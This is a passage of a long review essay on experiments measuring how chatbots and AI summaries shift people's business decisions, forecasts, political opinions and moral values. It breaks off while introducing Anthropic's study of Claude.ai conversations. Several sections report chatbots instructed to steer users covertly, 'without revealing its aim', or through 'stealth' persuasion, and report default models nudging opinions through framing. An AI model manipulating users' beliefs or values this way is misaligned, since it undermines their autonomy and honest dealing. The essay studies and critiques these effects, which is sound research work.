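*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. A random selection of them got access to an assistant built on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant made businesses that were already doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

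Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference in results seems to have come from which suggestions they carried out. A retrospective by the HBS AI Institute also stresses this choice, since an owner who receives five ideas and picks the wrong one may be worse off than with no AI. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the owners chose for themselves which advice to follow. If it is right, the owners who did worse lacked the judgement to choose among the assistant's ideas, and generic advice may do most harm to the people least able to tell which parts suit them.

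In an experiment described in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. Each privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the forecast in small groups or consult ChatGPT individually, and everyone forecast again. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts became more accurate.

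Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the two kinds of advice moved forecasts in different directions. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because all the forecasts concerned one share price on one date. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, although some users may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot.

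Tests of the models' own forecasts help explain the optimism. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, even though the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. In the Nvidia experiment, ChatGPT had no live market data, so a current chatbot that can search the news might influence executives differently.

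heise online's *AI as boss* describes a University of Cambridge experiment that used a simulated company, which let researchers observe results without waiting for a real market. GPT-4o outperformed human decision-makers on many measures but did badly when unexpected events occurred. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may handle shocks better. The result shows that a model can give good advice on average and still fail when a company most needs help.

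### Do agents make choices more alike?

An AI agent can make a choice for a person instead of advising them. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects consumer choices, measuring distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were with other people. In the first study, GPT-4o acted for 1,000 users, repeatedly choosing between two Facebook pages that the user already followed. A generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, made choices that were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. For a personalised agent, which had a description of the user, the gap was 0.08.

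The second study had a better baseline, because 348 people chose films, books and podcasts for themselves from lists of 150. The generic agent, now running on GPT-5 mini, chose items that were more popular than theirs by over two standard deviations. But the personalised agent's choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, though less varied for each person on one of two measures.

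These results suggest that an agent's tendency to choose popular options depends heavily on what it knows about the user, much as GPT-4o's strategy advice changed when it had specific facts about a company. However, unusual choices aren't necessarily suitable. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their personalised agents, except when the agent could see what they had already chosen in the same category. Similarly, the owner of the bracket factory could describe the business in detail and get unusual advice that still doesn't fit it.

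An agent's preferences may also change without warning. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that shopping agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that updating the model can substantially shift sellers' market shares. If the strategies chatbots recommend by default are equally unstable, a company could get different advice after an update even though its market had not changed.

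### Whether managers keep the model's criteria

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* examines how people define a strategic problem before looking for solutions. In a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, those helped by a language model came up with more options. Their options also became less focused when the model helped define the problem, but not when it helped only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers propose that the model's description of the problem anchored the search that followed. An owner who asks a chatbot "What is holding this factory back?" may therefore give it more influence than one who asks for ten ways to cut the cost of a bracket.

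That trial measured the options students considered while they had help, not how they approached later problems. The Nvidia experiment recorded forecasts made right after the consultation, and the trendslop simulations involved no managers. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit, which can change even if an owner's criteria stay the same. None of these studies tested whether managers keep a chatbot's criteria after they stop using it.

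A follow-up survey could ask managers to choose between pairs of plans, one cheaper and one more distinctive. Some pairs would have to be for companies like the bracket factory, where the cheaper plan is better. Otherwise, managers who had learned when differentiation works would look the same as managers who had merely come to prefer it.

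## Reading history through chatbot summaries

Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in a strike a century ago wants information rather than advice, so she has little reason to look for an opinion in the answer. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers still affect readers' opinions. Unlike the autocomplete researchers, who had slanted their assistants on purpose, they also tested what the model wrote when nobody had given it a political view.

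### Two protests, four versions

The researchers, most of them at Yale University, recruited 1,912 people who roughly matched the US population. Each participant read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, student groups campaigned for universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour, and many universities then set up departments of ethnic studies.

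The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a list of survey questions about political issues, with answers typical of one side.

After reading each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

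| Version | Average opinion | Reported difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative |

All three differences were statistically significant. The liberal framing had a similar effect on liberal, moderate and conservative readers, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative framing had a significant effect only among conservatives, at 0.17 points.

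Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning, which could have made the resulting texts less persuasive. If the reason were that people resist views they dislike, conservatives should have resisted the liberal version, and they didn't.

The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups, partly because the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each comparison would involve about 160 readers per version, and a test that small would usually miss a difference of 0.1. However, a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect overall. The finding about the default version is therefore less certain than the one about the liberal framing.

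### Slanting an account without a false statement

The researchers kept the facts accurate in every version and varied how the model presented them. The sentences below show how two writers could describe the Seattle strike differently while both telling the truth, though they don't come from the experiment.

| Method | Kinder to the strikers | Harsher on the strikers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Strikers' kitchens served thousands of meals a day. | The shipyard workers won no pay rise. |
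| Order | The strike was peaceful, though the mayor called it an attempted revolution. | The mayor called the strike an attempted revolution, though it was peaceful. |
| Motives | Shipyard workers wanted higher pay after wartime wage controls. | Some strikers wanted workers to take control of industry. |
| Word choice | 65,000 people walked out in solidarity with shipyard workers. | 65,000 strikers brought the city to a standstill. |

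A fact-checker who compared each sentence with the historical record would pass all eight. To object to either column, the checker would need a criterion for what a fair summary includes and which motives deserve a mention, and historians disagree about that. A reader who has never heard of the strike is in a worse position, because she doesn't know what the summary left out.

A factual quiz wouldn't expose the slant either, because the researchers made sure all four versions answered the same factual questions. Two readers could get every answer right and still come away with different impressions of the strikers.

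Some omissions are plain errors. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, reports that language models left the central event out of most of their video summaries. In a separate experiment, people watched a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and then read an AI summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary were less likely to remember the accident correctly than those who read an accurate one. Anyone could check these summaries against the videos, but people could not determine what mattered most about a five-day strike just by watching a recording of it.

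When a summary covers someone's own life, that person can say what mattered. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists examined models' summaries of people's life stories. The models often underemphasized emotionally important events, and they made events sound more positive than they had been for the person. A summary can have both of these flaws even if every statement in it is true.

### Wikipedia as the baseline

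Wikipedia's editors also choose which facts to include and how to describe them. In *Generating the Past*, a companion study that used the same two events, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write that no source can be "unbiased", including Wikipedia. They chose Wikipedia as the baseline because people commonly use it to look up history. They trimmed its articles to the length of the AI summaries and tried to keep the core information, but their decisions about what to cut also shaped the baseline.

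The experiment therefore measured the difference between two sources, not how far either was from neutral. If Wikipedia's account of the strike was harsher on the strikers than most historians would be, GPT-4o's could have been more balanced.

The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so the results don't show which text changed participants' opinions. If participants would have averaged 3.6 without reading anything, both texts made them more conservative, Wikipedia by 0.13 points and the default summary by 0.03. If they would have averaged 3.4, both texts made them more liberal.

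Both events were also left-wing protests, so the default summaries may have been liberal only because of their subject. Shu and colleagues checked this by generating summaries of similar events, including protests against unions and race riots against Black Americans. GPT-4o again tended to frame them liberally, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes a general leaning more likely, although calling a framing "liberal" requires a baseline for comparison, as in audits of chatbots' political answers.

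Choosing a baseline is easier when a model summarises a particular document. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries of news interviews and product reviews with the originals. Llama models and GPT-3.5 changed the framing, for instance from neutral to negative, in roughly 15 per cent of cases, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in 34.5 per cent. These models are old, but the method would work on newer ones. It doesn't work for a question about the Seattle strike, because there is no single original to compare with the answer.

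### How much a tenth of a point matters

A difference of 0.10 points could mean that one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest didn't. If you picked one reader of the default summary and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would hold the more liberal opinion about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.09 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or almost 0.2.

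Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5, the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". A change from 3.55 to 3.65 would be just as big without crossing that midpoint. In the autocomplete experiments, deliberately slanted suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a different five-point scale.

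The main reasons to take the effect seriously are how often people use chatbots and how many people use them. Karell, the senior author, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are "modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Karell and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT has more than 500 million weekly users. History teachers' political leanings differ, so their influence partly cancels out across a country, but a popular model's leaning does not if it gives everyone similar answers.

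Small slants may also spread from one person to another. The Oxford Internet Institute describes research by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues in which language models systematically altered the direction of people's social media posts on contested topics. Other users, including people who never use a chatbot, then read those posts.

However, the researchers chose events that were likely to produce an effect. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that they picked these two because few people know about them. Karell told Dolan that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have changed nothing, because many people already hold firm views about the attacks.

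An experiment on search engines partly supports this explanation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages included an AI-generated summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summaries moved attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 0.14 for the default history summaries. Summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, but summaries stressing harms did not show this pattern.

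Xu and colleagues also found that summaries stressing harms changed both attitudes and policy support, while summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes but had no significant effect on policy support. Similarly, a reader who comes to think better of the Seattle strikers may still vote the same way.

It is unknown whether the effects accumulate. A second summary with the same leaning might add less than the first, and readers also get information from newspapers, relatives and colleagues. Participants in the history experiment answered straight after reading, so the result is evidence of at most a temporary shift. With a larger audience, more people would experience that shift, but it wouldn't last longer. As in the autocomplete experiments, the answers don't show whether readers' criteria changed or only their knowledge of the facts.

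### What readers remembered, and what labels changed

The companion study tested what people learned from the summaries. In its first experiment, 193 people read either a GPT-4o summary of the Seattle strike or a blog post about it by University of Washington experts. The second experiment used Wikipedia and the three GPT-4o versions, and appears to involve the same 1,912 people as the opinion study. In both experiments, readers of the ordinary AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions than readers of the human-written text. A randomly chosen reader of the AI text would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the human one about 63 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

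The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard measures of readability, which may explain the advantage. The quiz design may also have contributed. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model the questions and answers before it wrote its summary. In the second, ChatGPT drafted questions that all the texts could answer, and the researchers chose three per event. ChatGPT may have tended to write questions about facts that its summaries would also emphasize.

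By contrast, Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening and health from either a chatbot or a web search. The chatbot users learned faster but remembered less, and the advice they later wrote contained fewer facts. These results are compatible with those of the history experiments, where everyone read one finished text, so the clearer text had the advantage. Web searchers had to read several sources and combine the information themselves, which may have helped them remember it.

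The difference in recall suggests that readers of the default summary may have become more liberal than Wikipedia readers partly because they took in more of a story about workers and students with grievances. If so, some of the 0.10 difference reflects clearer writing rather than a more liberal framing. But clarity can't explain the conservative version's effect, because its readers remembered slightly more than readers of the other AI versions and their opinions still moved the other way.

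The second experiment also told half the participants whether a person or an AI had written what they were about to read. The label made no significant difference to how much readers of the AI summaries remembered. Those readers outscored Wikipedia readers whether or not the summary had a political slant. But Karell and colleagues tested only how labels affect memory, so the results don't show whether a label weakens a slant's effect on opinions.

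Evidence on whether AI labels reduce a text's influence comes from openly persuasive writing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports more mixed results. In one experiment, people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

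Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since people can call an argument unconvincing and still be swayed by it. A more basic problem is that a label on a history summary shows who wrote the text but not which facts the writer left out. The brief warnings in the autocomplete experiment had a similar gap and didn't significantly reduce the shift in opinions.

### Summaries of online discussions

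Social media companies also use AI to summarise what other users think. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussions of political topics and tested two kinds of summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the main arguments in prose.

The percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. In polarised discussions, the prose summaries gave readers a false impression of balance and reduced how much their opinions changed. Even an accurate summary could give this impression, because "Some commenters support the plan, while others worry about the cost" is true whether the discussion splits evenly or nine to one.

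A smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily worse, because the people who comment on a post may be nothing like the wider public, and a reader may be right to resist their majority. Even so, she should know that it is a majority. The percentages show her this, but they can also lead her to treat a few dozen strangers as a sample of public opinion. A designer's choice between the two formats therefore affects whether readers are more likely to overlook the majority or to mistake its view for the public's.

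*Narratives and Perspectives*, the CHI 2026 map's review of the study, reports that GPT-4.5 wrote the discussions and that the summaries did not significantly affect people's willingness to join in. However, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries reduced participation in two experiments on simulated platforms, though they improved the quality of comments. People may not accurately predict whether they would take part, and they may also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people saw Amazon's AI summaries alongside customers' own reviews. They said they preferred the reviews but often underestimated how much the summaries had affected their opinion of the product.

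## Talking through moral dilemmas with a chatbot

The experiments on autocomplete and history summaries measured people's opinions on particular issues, but not the criteria behind those opinions. Two experiments from 2026 came closer to measuring those criteria. One measured how people ranked their general values before and after talking with a chatbot. The rankings changed, but the change had faded by the next task, minutes later. The other measured how wrong people thought particular acts were, and the change in their judgements lasted at least two weeks.

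### A thinking partner that gives no advice

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, each setting someone's ambitions or freedom against their ties to other people. In the first, a person has the chance of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. In the second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

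Participants considered the dilemmas one at a time, in varying order. For each, they read the post, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of 50. Three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, and the fourth was a control group.

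A hidden prompt described each chatbot as a "thinking partner" and told it not to say who was in the right, recommend an action, argue for any values or settle the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same question about "the main things worth weighing". Participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The control group read a fixed, AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the post. It appeared in the same window with the same "thinking partner" label, but they couldn't reply to it.

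### Measuring what people put first

The questionnaire is based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into four broad groups. Openness to change (independence and new experiences) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people) make up social focus.

Each item describes a person by what matters to them, such as being successful or helping friends. Participants rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. The researchers split the 57 items into three sets of 19 and used a different set after each dilemma, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

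Someone who answers 5 to every item has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to every item. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average answer from their score for each group of values, and then calculated:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are the number of items in each group. The other two items fall between groups and count only towards the person's average. A positive result means someone puts personal values ahead of social ones.

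### A shift that faded by the next dilemma

After the first dilemma, all four groups leaned towards social values, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second, the three chatbot groups leaned towards personal values. Compared with the control group, ChatGPT users had shifted by 0.43 points, Claude users by 0.38 and Gemini users by 0.31, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Higher self-enhancement scores account for more than half of this shift. Participants rated achievement and power as more important than before, but their raw ratings of concern for others changed little.

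After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant. Researchers therefore followed this temporary shift until it faded, which did not happen in the autocomplete and history experiments. However, about a third of the gap closed because the control group's score kept rising, not because the chatbot groups' scores fell. Each comparison also has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so part of the shift may have remained undetected.

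The cause of the shift is less certain. The chatbot groups spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so their judgements may have shifted partly because they thought about it for longer. The control text also added nothing to the post, while a conversation could raise new points. A control group that spent the same time making notes alone, or talking to another person, would show how much of the effect depends on a chatbot.

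Participants' advice also shared more words and meaning with the replies they had received than with replies the same chatbot had given someone else about the same dilemma. They rarely copied the chatbot's wording, since the longest run of shared content words averaged about one and a half. Some of the resemblance may come from the participants themselves. Someone who asks about the sibling's school will get replies about the school, and may mention it in her advice because she already had it in mind. Participants whose advice borrowed more from the chatbot did not shift their values significantly more than others did.

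Although the three chatbot groups moved in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in which values people ranked highest or in the advice they wrote. On a two-dimensional map of the advice, the dilemma explained 81 per cent of the variation and the participant's group only 0.6 per cent. Comparing only the texts would therefore have missed the shift in values. Users' ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed it either, because they did not significantly predict how far users shifted.

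### How raising a consideration can change a decision

Suppose the person with the job offer rates moving as +6 for her career and −5 for her relationship. If she gives her career 40 per cent of the weight and her relationship 60 per cent, the total is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6, and she stays. If she weights them equally, the total is +0.5, and she moves. A chatbot that asked three questions about her career and one about her partner could cause that change without giving her new facts or recommending either choice. She moves if her career gets more than about 45 per cent of the weight, so a small change in emphasis would change her decision only if she was already close to undecided.

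Rahman and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their experiment. Ideas people have just thought about come to mind more easily and influence their next judgement, but this effect weakens with time. The three chatbots may have pushed in the same direction because leading models tend to express values typical of Western, educated and wealthy societies, as earlier research has found.

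The timing fits this explanation, but the researchers do not report how much of each conversation dealt with personal considerations and how much with social ones. They found that each chatbot's replies to different people were much more alike than the people's own messages. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the replies averaged about 0.89 and the participants' messages between 0.49 and 0.56. If a chatbot emphasised personal considerations, most of its users probably saw that emphasis.

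Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, deliberately varied what chatbots emphasised. They had 336 Americans discuss the US defence budget with one of three chatbots that used the same facts. One was neutral, one stressed domestic needs such as education and health care, and one framed the facts in favour of higher defence spending. Compared with participants who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two moved towards the position their chatbot favoured.

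However, more than half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending became firmer in their original view. The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they had recruited, some for sending too few messages, which may have made the groups less comparable. They had instructed two of the chatbots to steer people, so the result shows that a chatbot's emphasis can change a choice, but doesn't establish whether this happens with ordinary chatbots.

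### A chatbot instructed to change moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each act from 1 to 9 on how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

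In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's judgement. It argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four conversations, a control chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

The persuading chatbot also worked largely through emphasis. Its instructions suggested bringing up foreseeable harm and the number of people affected to make users stricter, and motives and the pressure of the situation to make them more lenient. It was supposed to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. Its style was close to that of Rahman and colleagues' thinking partner, but it steered users in a fixed direction.

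The table shows average immorality ratings for the 26 people who had conversations of all three kinds and returned two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The shifts in both directions were statistically significant, and the control ratings did not change significantly. Views on punishment showed no consistent change. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence, which doesn't follow, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

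### Did the effect grow?

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of d = 0.735 for leniency and 1.576 for strictness just after the conversations. Two weeks later, the figures were 1.038 and 2.269 (the abstract gives the last one as 2.069). They conclude that the effect strengthened, but the evidence for this is weak because ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements in either direction.

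The reported effect sizes also appear to be wrong. Cohen's d is an average change divided by a standard deviation, but the reported figures look like the standard deviations themselves. For example, if the ratings of 26 people rise by 1.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.576, the p-value after correcting for three comparisons is 0.001, as the paper reports. Treating the other three figures as standard deviations also gives the reported p-values, or values very close to them. If this reading is right, d was about 0.54 for leniency and 0.79 for strictness just after the conversations, and 0.51 and 0.65 two weeks later. By then the average rating had moved slightly further, but people's changes also varied more, so the standardised effect was a little smaller.

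It is also unclear how much of the two-week change came from the chatbot. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day tends to give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The chatbot always argued for leniency when the first rating was high, so this drift would look like persuasion. The drift doesn't show up in the control group's average because high ratings fall while low ones rise, and the changes offset each other.

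Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings at 5. During the experiment, neither half changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that people's unpersuaded ratings were moving closer to their persuaded ones. To show how much of the effect lasted, the researchers would have to compare the whole change, from first rating to last, with that of control ratings that started equally high or low, and they do not report that comparison.

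### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

Instructing a chatbot to argue one side keeps it pushing in that direction, which may strengthen its effect on users' opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared instructed and uninstructed chatbots in one experiment. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved that way by 0.96 points compared with a control group that talked to no chatbot. With no assigned position, the model still moved opinions 0.37 points in the same direction. When told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it moved them 0.38 points the other way.

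In that experiment, the model's default leaning shifted opinions about two-fifths as much as instructing it to lean the same way. A smaller effect is harder to detect as it fades, even if it fades at the same rate. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect of an instruction also lasts longer.

When a chatbot is instructed to promote a view, its effect on users' attitudes often weakens over time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift fell to 0.101 after three weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42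 per cent of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. An instruction might therefore explain why some effect remained after two weeks, but not why the effect would grow.

The two experiments also differed in whether they measured ratings of a particular dilemma or general priorities. A participant who sees the dilemma about the manager and his relative again may remember the chatbot's argument, or just her own second rating. Her general priorities may depend more on what she has in mind at the time. Rahman and colleagues' participants had moved on to a new dilemma, and its considerations could have displaced the ones the chatbot raised. If they had gone back to the earlier dilemma, the shift might have reappeared.

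Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure general moral principles. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from outcomes. A harmful act produced a greater good in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. Someone who rejects the harm in both cases leans towards rules, while someone who accepts it only when it does more good than harm leans towards outcomes. Participants moved towards their chatbot's principles and were still closer to them two weeks later. But the researchers calculated these leanings from answers to the same 20 dilemmas each time, so people who simply remembered their verdicts would appear to have changed their principles.

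General attitudes can stay changed, at least when a chatbot openly teaches them. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, measured how ready 400 people were to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. In the treatment group, a chatbot explained the idea and asked questions that led people to apply it to their own lives. Their scores rose 0.19 points more on a 7-point scale than those of a control group that had an unrelated conversation of similar length. The difference was the same two weeks later. This makes it unlikely that the shift Rahman and colleagues found faded only because values are general. However, the treatment group may also have learned which answers sounded humble.

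| Experiment | What the chatbot changed | Last measurement | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal values | Minutes later | Close to none |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of particular acts | Two weeks | About 120% (stricter), 130% (lenient), natural drift included |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards rules or outcomes | Two weeks | About 59% (rules), 74% (outcomes) |
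| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | Two weeks | All |
| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |

Repeated questions may also explain why the change lasted. Teng's, Lyu's and Mahjabin's teams asked people the same questions before the conversation, just after it and two weeks later. People like to be consistent, so giving a new answer straight after the conversation may make them more likely to give it again later. Rahman and colleagues used new items each time, which made it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers.

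Chance may also have contributed. Teng and colleagues' figures for stricter judgements come from only 26 people, and estimates from such small groups vary widely. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size.

Regular use might turn temporary shifts into lasting ones, but the main experiment by Velez and colleagues found little sign of this. For eight weeks, a chatbot had instructions to argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Across 3,160 people, this moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation devoted to the subject. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. However, 40 per cent of the users whose chatbot had these instructions never saw it mention basic income. A chatbot's tendency to stress personal ambition could affect conversations about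 jobs, families and money, so users would encounter it much more often.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of three conversations of equal length. One group would discuss a dilemma with an uninstructed chatbot, another would discuss it with a chatbot instructed to push in the direction the uninstructed one leans, and a control group would talk about something unrelated. The researchers would need a pilot study to find which way the uninstructed chatbot leans. If they based the direction on each participant's first answer, natural drift in the answers would again look like persuasion.

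Everyone would then judge the dilemma they had discussed and a new one, and complete a value questionnaire with items they had not seen before. A random half of each group would do this straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The other half would do it only after two weeks. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result after two weeks |
|---|---|
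| Instructions make effects last | Verdicts and value priorities remain shifted only in the instructed group |
| Verdicts last longer than priorities | With either chatbot, verdicts on the discussed dilemma remain shifted but value priorities do not |
| Repeated questions preserve the change | The shift remains only among people who also answered straight after the conversation |
| Small samples produced the contrast | In larger groups, the two chatbots' effects fade at similar rates on every measure |

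The design would also show whether more than one explanation is right. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a remaining shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Three conversations and two measurement schedules make six groups, or about 2,400 people in all. The researchers would also have to ask participants how much they had used chatbots in the meantime.

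## Asking a chatbot for verdicts, and why users approve of them

In the moral dilemma experiments, researchers chose the dilemmas and told the chatbots how to behave. In everyday use, people ask chatbots outright who is right in their own quarrels or what they should do about their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often such conversations could lead users astray. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

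### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues explain what they were looking for with the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might give her the false belief that the land is degraded scrub, when it is home to endangered species. She might know the facts but come under pressure during the conversation to put economic needs above the environment, although she doesn't rank them that way. Or she might know the facts and value the forest, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment. If the comment doesn't express her position, submitting it would conflict with her values.

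The badly drafted comment is an example of substitution. Her judgement would shift if she started putting the economy first, while a false belief could change her verdict without changing her criteria.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide, so the researchers treat deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

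One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Occasionally asking for the chatbot's opinion on a question of values counts as mild, and saying "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

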